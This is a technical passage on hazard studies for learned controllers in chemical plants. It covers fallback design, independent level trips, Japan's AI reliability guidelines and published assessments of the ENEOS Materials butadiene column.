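Suppose the level is 79% and the base is filling at 2 t/h when an operator restarts a monitor that can adjust only the draw. The draw needs 14 minutes to catch up, and by then the level is 83%. Every command the monitor gives is correct, but it started too late. The DCS should check the level and its trend before it lets anyone restart the monitor or return the optimizer to automatic.

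Hobbs and colleagues say the filter should be completely independent of the main controller. Yet in their control structure, the network, the filter and the second monitor all receive the same position data, so one bad sensor could give all three wrong data. They rely on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window, to catch such an error. Operators cannot see the level inside the column, so they need a second level measurement.

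The filter also does not protect against the other aircraft's jet wash, and the requirements include telling the pilot about such gaps. Operators similarly need to know that a level monitor does not detect flooded trays. The analysis preceded the system's development, so it provides questions for a review rather than evidence that such a filter works. It leaves designers to set acceptable rates for missed and unnecessary interventions.

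*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that the monitoring plan for its trail-recommendation program did not ensure that an operator would regularly check the dashboard.

TR 5469 allows a monitor to be a learned model if developers can justify how independent it is of the main controller. But a second network trained in the column's simulator would have the same blind spot about liquid on the trays as the main controller. CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

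### Why the fallback needs its own study

CISA wants plants to be able to switch AI-enabled processes back to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. A plant still has to decide which targets apply after the switch. On the column, each flow loop keeps its last target, which may have been right only for a few minutes.

Suppose the level is 78% and the optimizer has raised the draw to 12 t/h to bring it down. The server then fails. With the other flows at their normal values, the balance is

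28 + 22 − (5 × 8) − 12 = −2 t/h

and the base runs dry in about two hours and 20 minutes. The last target was a sensible temporary correction, but it becomes a hazard when nothing ends it.

A better fallback would start an ordinary level loop in the DCS, which would begin with the present draw and adjust it to bring the level towards 50%. This works if the server has failed, but not if the optimizer stopped because the level reading was frozen, since the loop would use the same reading. That case needs a second level measurement or a planned shutdown. The team should therefore study the fallback once for each reason the optimizer might stop.

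The study team should also decide how the optimizer restarts. If an envelope check stops and restarts it every few minutes, control keeps passing back and forth while the column is upset. A latched fallback, which stays in place until an operator ends it, avoids this.

Operators may be out of practice when they take over from the optimizer. CISA lists the loss of manual skills as a risk of relying on AI. If the optimizer drops out three times a year and the plant has five shift crews, each crew deals with a dropout about once every 20 months. The plant could run one shift a month without the optimizer and rotate it among the crews, so each crew practises every five months. This would reduce production slightly but would also test the fallback.

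### The high-level trip and the independence test

None of these measures guarantees that the base will not overfill, so the study should ask for a high-level trip with its own transmitter.

The team still has to check what the trip shuts. Suppose it closes only the feed valve, while the optimizer has moved the targets to their worst clamps for a rising level. The balance becomes

30 − (5 × 4) − 5 = 5 t/h

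so the base keeps filling for as long as the reflux lasts. Closing the reflux valve as well stops the inflow, but boiling and the draw then remove 25 t/h, and the base goes from 90% full to dry in about 13 minutes, ignoring liquid still on the trays. The trip therefore has to shut off the steam and the draw too, and each of these actions needs its own worksheet row.

A safeguard passes the independence test for a given row if the cause in that row cannot also disable it. The team lists everything the safeguard needs in order to work, including its sensor, logic, power, valve and any person who has to respond. It then removes whatever the cause would affect and asks whether the rest could still prevent the hazard. The team has to repeat the test for each cause:

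| Safeguard | Server stops | Level transmitter sticks | Liquid becomes 6% lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope check on the server | Fails | May miss it | May detect it |
| Monitor in the DCS | Passes | Fails | Acts late |
| 80% alarm | Passes | Fails | Sounds at a true level of 85% |
| Trip with its own transmitter of the same type | Passes | Passes | Acts at a true level of 96% |
| Trip with a transmitter that works on another principle | Passes | Passes | Passes |

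The last column assumes that the existing transmitter infers level from the weight of the liquid, so a second one of that type would read low as well. In the worst-clamp case, a trip at a true level of 96% would leave less than a minute before the base was full. A separate transmitter is therefore not enough if it has the same weakness as the first.

Shared causes also limit how much credit the team can take for two safeguards together. If the alarm response fails once in 10 demands and the trip once in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 1,000 demands. But if one demand in 200 comes with a fault that disables both, the pair fails at least once in 200 demands.

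The optimizer needs a signal when the trip has acted, but the connection should carry data only from the trip to the DCS. If the server could write to the trip, a server fault could change the trip's limit or bypass the trip.

### When the record stops applying

The finished study covers one version of the model, on one plant, with one set of safeguards. Its record should describe all three precisely enough for someone who was not at the meetings to check them.

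| Entry | What to state for the column | When the record no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checksum of the weights file and the order of the 40 inputs | The server runs a different file or list |
| Training envelope | Feed and pressure ranges, combinations covered, and exclusions such as start-ups | The plant starts operating outside it |
| Clamps | Every range, rate limit and combined limit, and the computer that applies it | Someone changes a limit or moves it to another computer |
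| Tests | Simulator version, conditions tried, number of runs and all failures | Engineers find an error in the simulator that could change the results |
| Fallback and trip | Settings, instruments and dates of the last tests | Someone changes or bypasses them, or a test is overdue |
| Demand rate | One demand a year, with the reasons | Demands are clearly more frequent |

If demands arrive at random and average one a year, the chance of four or more in a year is about one in 50, so four should prompt a review.

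Software can check some entries. In addition to the server's checksum test, the DCS can compare its clamps with the approved values each day, and a weekly report can count the hours outside the training envelope. CISA recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs, which would let engineers replay a suspicious period. People need to report other changes, such as a new tray design, which might change how the column responds while leaving every reading within its old range.

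CISA recommends continuously updating models with new plant data, partly because process changes can make a model less accurate. This conflicts with keeping the record valid, since ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification as the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. A plant can collect new data all year but release a new version only when it has time to repeat the tests and review the affected rows of the record. If an entry stops being valid before then, the plant should switch off the optimizer and use the fallback until the team has reviewed the change.

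## Published hazard analyses in chemical, energy and nuclear facilities

A completed hazard study lists ways to damage a plant, so the owner has good reason not to publish it. Companies and governments are more willing to publish reliability assessments, which examine whether a model performs well enough for its job, and descriptions of the safeguards around it. Neither traces the causes and consequences of a deviation as a hazard study does. The most detailed examples of these assessments and descriptions come from Japan.

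### Japan's guidelines on AI in plant safety

In November 2020, Japan's industry and labour ministries and its national fire agency published guidance on machine learning in refineries and chemical plants. A second edition, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), followed in March. One plant owner told the drafters that his company could not trust AI with important equipment until somebody had assessed the AI's reliability. He said the company could use AI on unimportant equipment, but that equipment might not need inspecting.

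The guidelines set out a method for assessing reliability. They cover harm from the wrong output of one machine-learning component at one plant, but not hardware failures, other software, operators' procedures or cyber attacks. A team that followed only the guidelines would therefore miss many of the faults that a CHAZOP finds around the column's optimizer, such as a power failure or a burst of stored messages. The Liaison Council also requires management of change when a new component alters the plant's equipment or procedures, but it leaves the method to other documents.

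The assessment has three levels of quality, which the guidelines illustrate for several uses of AI. For a system that proposes operating settings, they work like this:

- Quality in use is what the whole system must achieve. The safety example is that the equipment never runs outside its allowable limits.
- External quality is what the learned component must do to make that possible. In the example, it keeps the settings it proposes within ranges that match those limits.
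- Internal quality covers how the developers build, test and maintain the component. It has eight parts, including the coverage of the data and the stability of the trained model.

Deriving external quality from quality in use can miss a hazard. In the example column, the optimizer's three small changes satisfy the external quality because they keep every target within its range, but they slowly overfill the base, which violates the quality in use. A company could test the component thoroughly against those ranges and still have an unsafe column.

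### Setting the risk-avoidance level

Each external quality concerns either performance or risk avoidance, and the company gives it a level. The performance levels are 0 for an exploratory trial, 1 for a target the company would like to meet, and 2 for a target that it must meet or that is very demanding.

The risk-avoidance levels are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Level 1 corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of the four on IEC's scale, and the others subdivide the range below SIL 1. The Liaison Council prohibits giving a learned component any safety function at SIL 2 or higher. To use a learned component at SIL 1, a company must meet the ordinary functional safety standard as well as reach risk-avoidance level 1.

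For simpler cases, the company reads the level from a table, slightly condensed here:

| Worst harm from a wrong output | Output acts directly on the plant | A person confirms each decision | Output is only information for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or damage of at least 100 million yen | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury that needs treatment, or at least 10 million yen | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
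| Scratches, or less than 10 million yen | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, if people can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If overfilling the example column would cause 30 million yen of damage to the trays but hurt nobody, the optimizer needs a SIL assessment in automatic mode. In advisory mode, where it only informs the operators, its level is 0.2. That falls to 0.1 if the plant adds an external safety mechanism, the guidelines' term for a check outside the model that can limit or override its output. The check must run continuously, and its designers must base it on a SIL assessment.

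A separate high-level trip instead reduces the harm that the company has to assume. If the company can show that the trip prevents the damage, the optimizer moves to the bottom row and its level is 0, even in automatic mode. The optimizer would then need only standard quality control rather than a SIL assessment, without any change to the model.

This is partly reasonable, since the trip works whatever the model has learned. But the table treats all wrong outputs as frequent, however often they occur. That is cautious until the trip moves the optimizer to the bottom row, where an optimizer that sets off the trip ten times a year gets level 0, the same as one that sets it off once in ten years. The difference appears only in the separate calculation for the trip, where IEC requires a stated demand rate. ISO and IEC's report on AI is stricter, since it does not count an AI system as separate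 from the safety function if the system changes how often a trip has to act.

The Liaison Council gives no credit for redundancy between learned components and assesses a group of models that vote on an answer as a single model. A conventional program that checks the model can count as an external safety mechanism if the company confirms that the program is reliable.

### How HAZOP results enter the assessment

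The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists the relation to HAZOP first among the changes in the second edition. It also mentions failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail.

The HAZOP first helps to decide whether the learned component needs a new SIL assessment. Equipment covered by the functional safety standards normally does, but the Liaison Council allows an exemption if an established method has already confirmed that the plant is safe. It gives three examples:

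- the HAZOP found no dangerous scenarios at all;
- the machine-learning system neither starts a dangerous scenario nor helps one to spread;
- the plant has a sufficiently reliable automatic shutdown.

Even then, the company must check the table, and an entry of "SIL assessment" there overrides the exemption. The HAZOP also helps the company choose the row, because the consequences it lists show how bad a wrong output could be. If the company cannot justify the HAZOP's results, it must not use them to choose the row.

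The example column would not currently qualify for an exemption, because its HAZOP lists the optimizer as a cause of "more level" and it has no high-level trip. With the proposed trip in place, the company could argue for an exemption under the third example.

The second example is easier to misuse. A HAZOP done before the optimizer was installed cannot include it as a cause. Even a new HAZOP could miss the three small changes if the team considered one flow at a time, and the company would then have a document that appears to show the optimizer is safe. The guidelines use the HAZOP as an input but do not explain how to run one on a learned component.

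Hazard analysis is also part of the requirements for internal quality, which has its own grades from 1 to 3. At grade 1, developers only have to record the main causes of poor quality. Grade 2 requires a risk analysis with some engineering coverage, and the checklist suggests using an existing SIL assessment, a fault tree (a diagram that traces an accident back through combinations of failures) or STPA. At grade 3, such an analysis is mandatory.

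The stricter of the two external levels determines the grade. Either risk avoidance at 0.2 or performance at level 2 leads to grade 2. Two controllers with the same hazards could therefore need different depths of risk analysis because one has a tougher production target. The extra analysis does no harm, but the controller with the easier target may get too little for its hazards.

A company can also satisfy a requirement by explaining why it does not apply. Reviewers of a finished assessment should read these explanations closely, because a completed checklist may contain many of them.

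### Two published assessments of operating systems

Seven assessments of industrial projects accompanied the second edition, and the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) condenses them. Five are for systems that look for problems such as corroded pipes, worn catalysts or early signs of a fault. The other two are for systems that choose operating settings:

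| | ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Yokogawa and JSR |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Supervised, from past process data | Reinforcement learning in a process simulator |
| Test data | Process data | The past year of data from the real plant |
| Who acts on the output | It goes directly to the plant | An operator decides whether to use it |
| Safety aims | Stay within safe ranges; report conditions outside the training data | Stay within safe ranges; give stable output in varied conditions |
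| Performance aims | Few alarms; high combined value of production and energy savings | Better energy efficiency than before |
| Other protection | Interlocks and safety valves | The operator; interlocks and alarms |

The model from ENEOS, an oil company, and Preferred Networks, an AI developer, learned how past process data relate to later results such as product properties and flow. The system uses this to choose settings, so it is closer to an MPC with a learned process model than to the column's optimizer. The slides present automatic control as a future vision. At the time, people still monitored and ran the plant around the clock.

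The system's most useful safety feature is meant to tell the operator when the plant is outside the conditions in the training data. The companies identified the dangerous error as reporting that conditions are familiar when they are not. They aimed to keep the rate of this error below a certain level, which the summary does not give. A plant could estimate the rate by deliberately leaving some conditions out of the training data and counting how often the system fails to flag them.

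The companies wanted as close to zero DCS alarms from disturbances as possible, which would spare the operators a lot of work. But a controller that held the example column's base at 79% would never set off the 80% alarm, and it would leave very little room for an upset. An alarm count therefore needs a second measure, such as the average distance from each limit.

Yokogawa supplies control systems, and JSR, a chemical company, owned the plant. Their model's inputs include the feed to a distillation column, temperatures and the amount of product. Testing the model on a year of plant records exposes it to real weather, feed changes and instrument noise, none of which a simulator reproduces perfectly.

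However, recorded data cannot show how the column would have responded to the model. Suppose an operator left a valve 40% open and the level rose by two points over the next 15 minutes. If the model would have opened the valve to 45%, the records do not contain the level that would have followed, because the next reading reflects the operator's choice. Engineers can use such a test to check whether thousands of separate recommendations are sensible, but they need a simulator or a live trial to learn whether a series of them keeps the column stable.

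The two companies also set a target for the "prediction accuracy" of the operating settings, but they do not define the term in the summary. If it means agreement with the settings past operators chose, a model that has found a better way to run the column would score badly.

Neither summary gives the risk-avoidance level the companies chose. According to the guidelines, ENEOS and Preferred Networks assigned performance level 2 to their production and energy target, so grade 2 or higher applies to most of their internal quality, including the risk analysis. But the summary includes neither that analysis nor a HAZOP worksheet. Both records are reliability assessments, and readers cannot use them to check which hazards the companies considered.

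The guidelines describe another controller, from the engineering company Chiyoda, for changing a refinery from one crude oil to another. Roughly once every three days, an experienced operator has to adjust more than ten settings together for about half a day, and a mistake can damage equipment. Chiyoda's system learned in a simulator and shows the operator suggested settings. A plant could not deal with the system's hazards by turning it off whenever conditions change, because it is meant to be used during those changes. But about 120 changeovers a year would give engineers evidence quickly. If a year passed without a dangerous suggestion, they could put the rate below about 2.5% per changeover with 95% confidence, assuming the changeovers were independent and similar.

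### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The column in the Yokogawa and JSR record is almost certainly the one that later became the best-known example of reinforcement learning in a chemical plant. It now belongs to ENEOS Materials, which Process Worldwide's *Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI to Be Officially Used for Chemical Plant* identifies as JSR's former elastomers business. The guidelines describe a Yokogawa system for a butadiene plant. Their figure and the one in the JSR record have the same caption, which explains that people decide whether to use the suggested values. The record does not name the product, so the match is an inference. Despite the similar name, this is not the system that ENEOS developed with Preferred Networks.

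The fullest account is *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global. It reports a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. The learned controller runs a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Sakura's team chose this task because neither PID nor the plant's more advanced control had solved it, and they didn't change the loops that already worked.

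The team trained the model in a simulator built from plant data. Engineers then reviewed its control actions and sent it back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy savings unclear. For the next six months, operators looked at each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have made about 17,500 decisions. The article does not give the number of recommendations they rejected or their reasons, from which other plants could learn a lot about the model.

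The model then took direct control for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Sakura, there were no manual takeovers and no off-specification product in that time. During the next year, the model coped with a swing of about 40°C between seasons and a feed that varied from day to day, and the column needed about 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in 2023, and Sakura says it has now run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* also describes it as part of the plant's normal operation.

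The article describes four safeguards: rule-based limits on the model, the existing alarms, the existing interlocks, and the operators' ability to switch the model off. Sakura's principle was that the model should never be the only safety barrier. The safeguards are sensible, but the article does not connect any of them to a particular hazard.

The controller's main job is to hold a level, so a HAZOP team would ask about the level measurement. If the alarm, the interlock and the model share one transmitter, a stuck reading could disable all three, as it disables the alarm on the example column. The team would also ask whether the rules limit the two valves separately or together.

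Sakura describes switching the model off as a return to conventional DCS operation, but for this column that meant a person moving two valves every 15 minutes. The fallback is therefore largely manual, and after four years of automatic control, some operators may never have run the column this way for a whole shift.

### What the running time can support

Yokogawa (2022) announced that the 35-day test had confirmed that reinforcement learning could be applied safely in an actual plant. The test was a real achievement, since it showed that the model could run the column at all. It says much less about rare failures. For 35 days without a dangerous error, the 3/T bound from the process HAZOP gives

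3 / (35/365) ≈ 31 a year

and for four years it gives

3 / 4 = 0.75 a year

The longer record is much stronger evidence, but it is still well short of the 30 years needed to support the usual assumption of 0.1 dangerous failures a year. Any retraining during the recorded period would weaken it further. Sakura's statement about model-related problems may not cover the same events as a count of dangerous errors, which would include those an operator or interlock caught in time.

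Yokogawa (2023) defines this kind of AI as robust enough to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before. A hazard study would need to establish the limits of that robustness. ENEOS and Preferred Networks took a more cautious approach by having their system report unfamiliar conditions. A robust controller can also report such conditions, but an operator who hears only about its robustness might leave it running for too long.

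Moving from advice to direct control also changes the reliability assessment. In the JSR record, operators decided whether to use each output, which the guidelines treat as information only. If the worst harm was under 10 million yen of damage, the table would have given level 0.1. For the same harm under direct control, the table calls for a SIL assessment unless people could easily avoid the harm or independent protection prevented it. The Liaison Council advises companies that plan to reduce human involvement to consider the higher level in advance. ENEOS Materials may well have done so, but the Control Global article does not mention a second assessment.

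The government also had an interest in the project. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* reports that the industry ministry selected the project for a subsidy programme in 2020, and the same ministry helped write the guidelines. The safety case would therefore benefit from a review by someone who did not sell, buy or subsidise the system, though the ministry's involvement is no reason to doubt that the column runs well.

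### Nuclear and energy facilities

Japanese researchers have begun to adapt the guidelines for nuclear power. In *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*, Kashimata, Kono and colleagues compared the quality that petrochemical and nuclear plants need from machine learning and surveyed its possible uses in reactor design, operation and decommissioning. In a companion paper with the same main title, Kawai, Onodera and colleagues worked on a simpler way to set the risk-avoidance level. Their team includes researchers from Mitsubishi Research Institute, the reactor builder Hitachi-GE and the University of Tokyo.

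The existing table would suit a reactor poorly because it would not distinguish a program that advises operators from one that moves a control rod. A wrong output that could contribute to a serious accident belongs in the top row, where every entry is "SIL assessment" however closely people supervise the model. Both papers concern a draft method of reliability assessment, and neither is a hazard study of a particular reactor.

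Published work on energy systems is more varied. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, which covers the kind of equipment that cools data centres, mainly describes safeguards. Kurd and Kelly's work on a gas turbine engine presents a design method that they tried in simulation.

The hydropower paper on a spillway gate is a hazard study of cyber risk. A plant with a learned controller could reuse some of its rows for a CHAZOP, but would have to add rows on how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

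### What a plant could publish

Researchers in other fields have published more of their hazard analyses. Bowers and Thomas published the weaknesses in the XQ-58A's protections identified using STPA, and the insulin researchers published their loss scenarios. The published accounts of the butadiene column give much better evidence of long operation than these studies do, but much less information about what could go wrong.

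A worksheet for that column would need only about 20 rows. Applying the eight guidewords from the earlier deviation list to each of the two valves gives 16 rows. If each valve can be too far open, correct or too far closed, there are also 3² − 1 = 8 abnormal combinations, and the four with both valves wrong would each add a row. ENEOS Materials could remove instrument numbers and exact limits before publishing the worksheet, and other plants could still see which causes the team considered and which safeguards it credited for each.

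Operating records would be just as useful. Yearly counts of level alarms, interlock trips and manual takeovers, compared with those from the last years of manual control, would show whether the model has made the column's protection act more or less often. The plant probably has most of these numbers in its DCS already. It would also need to state the model version for each year, so that readers could tell whether the four years of experience were with one controller or several.
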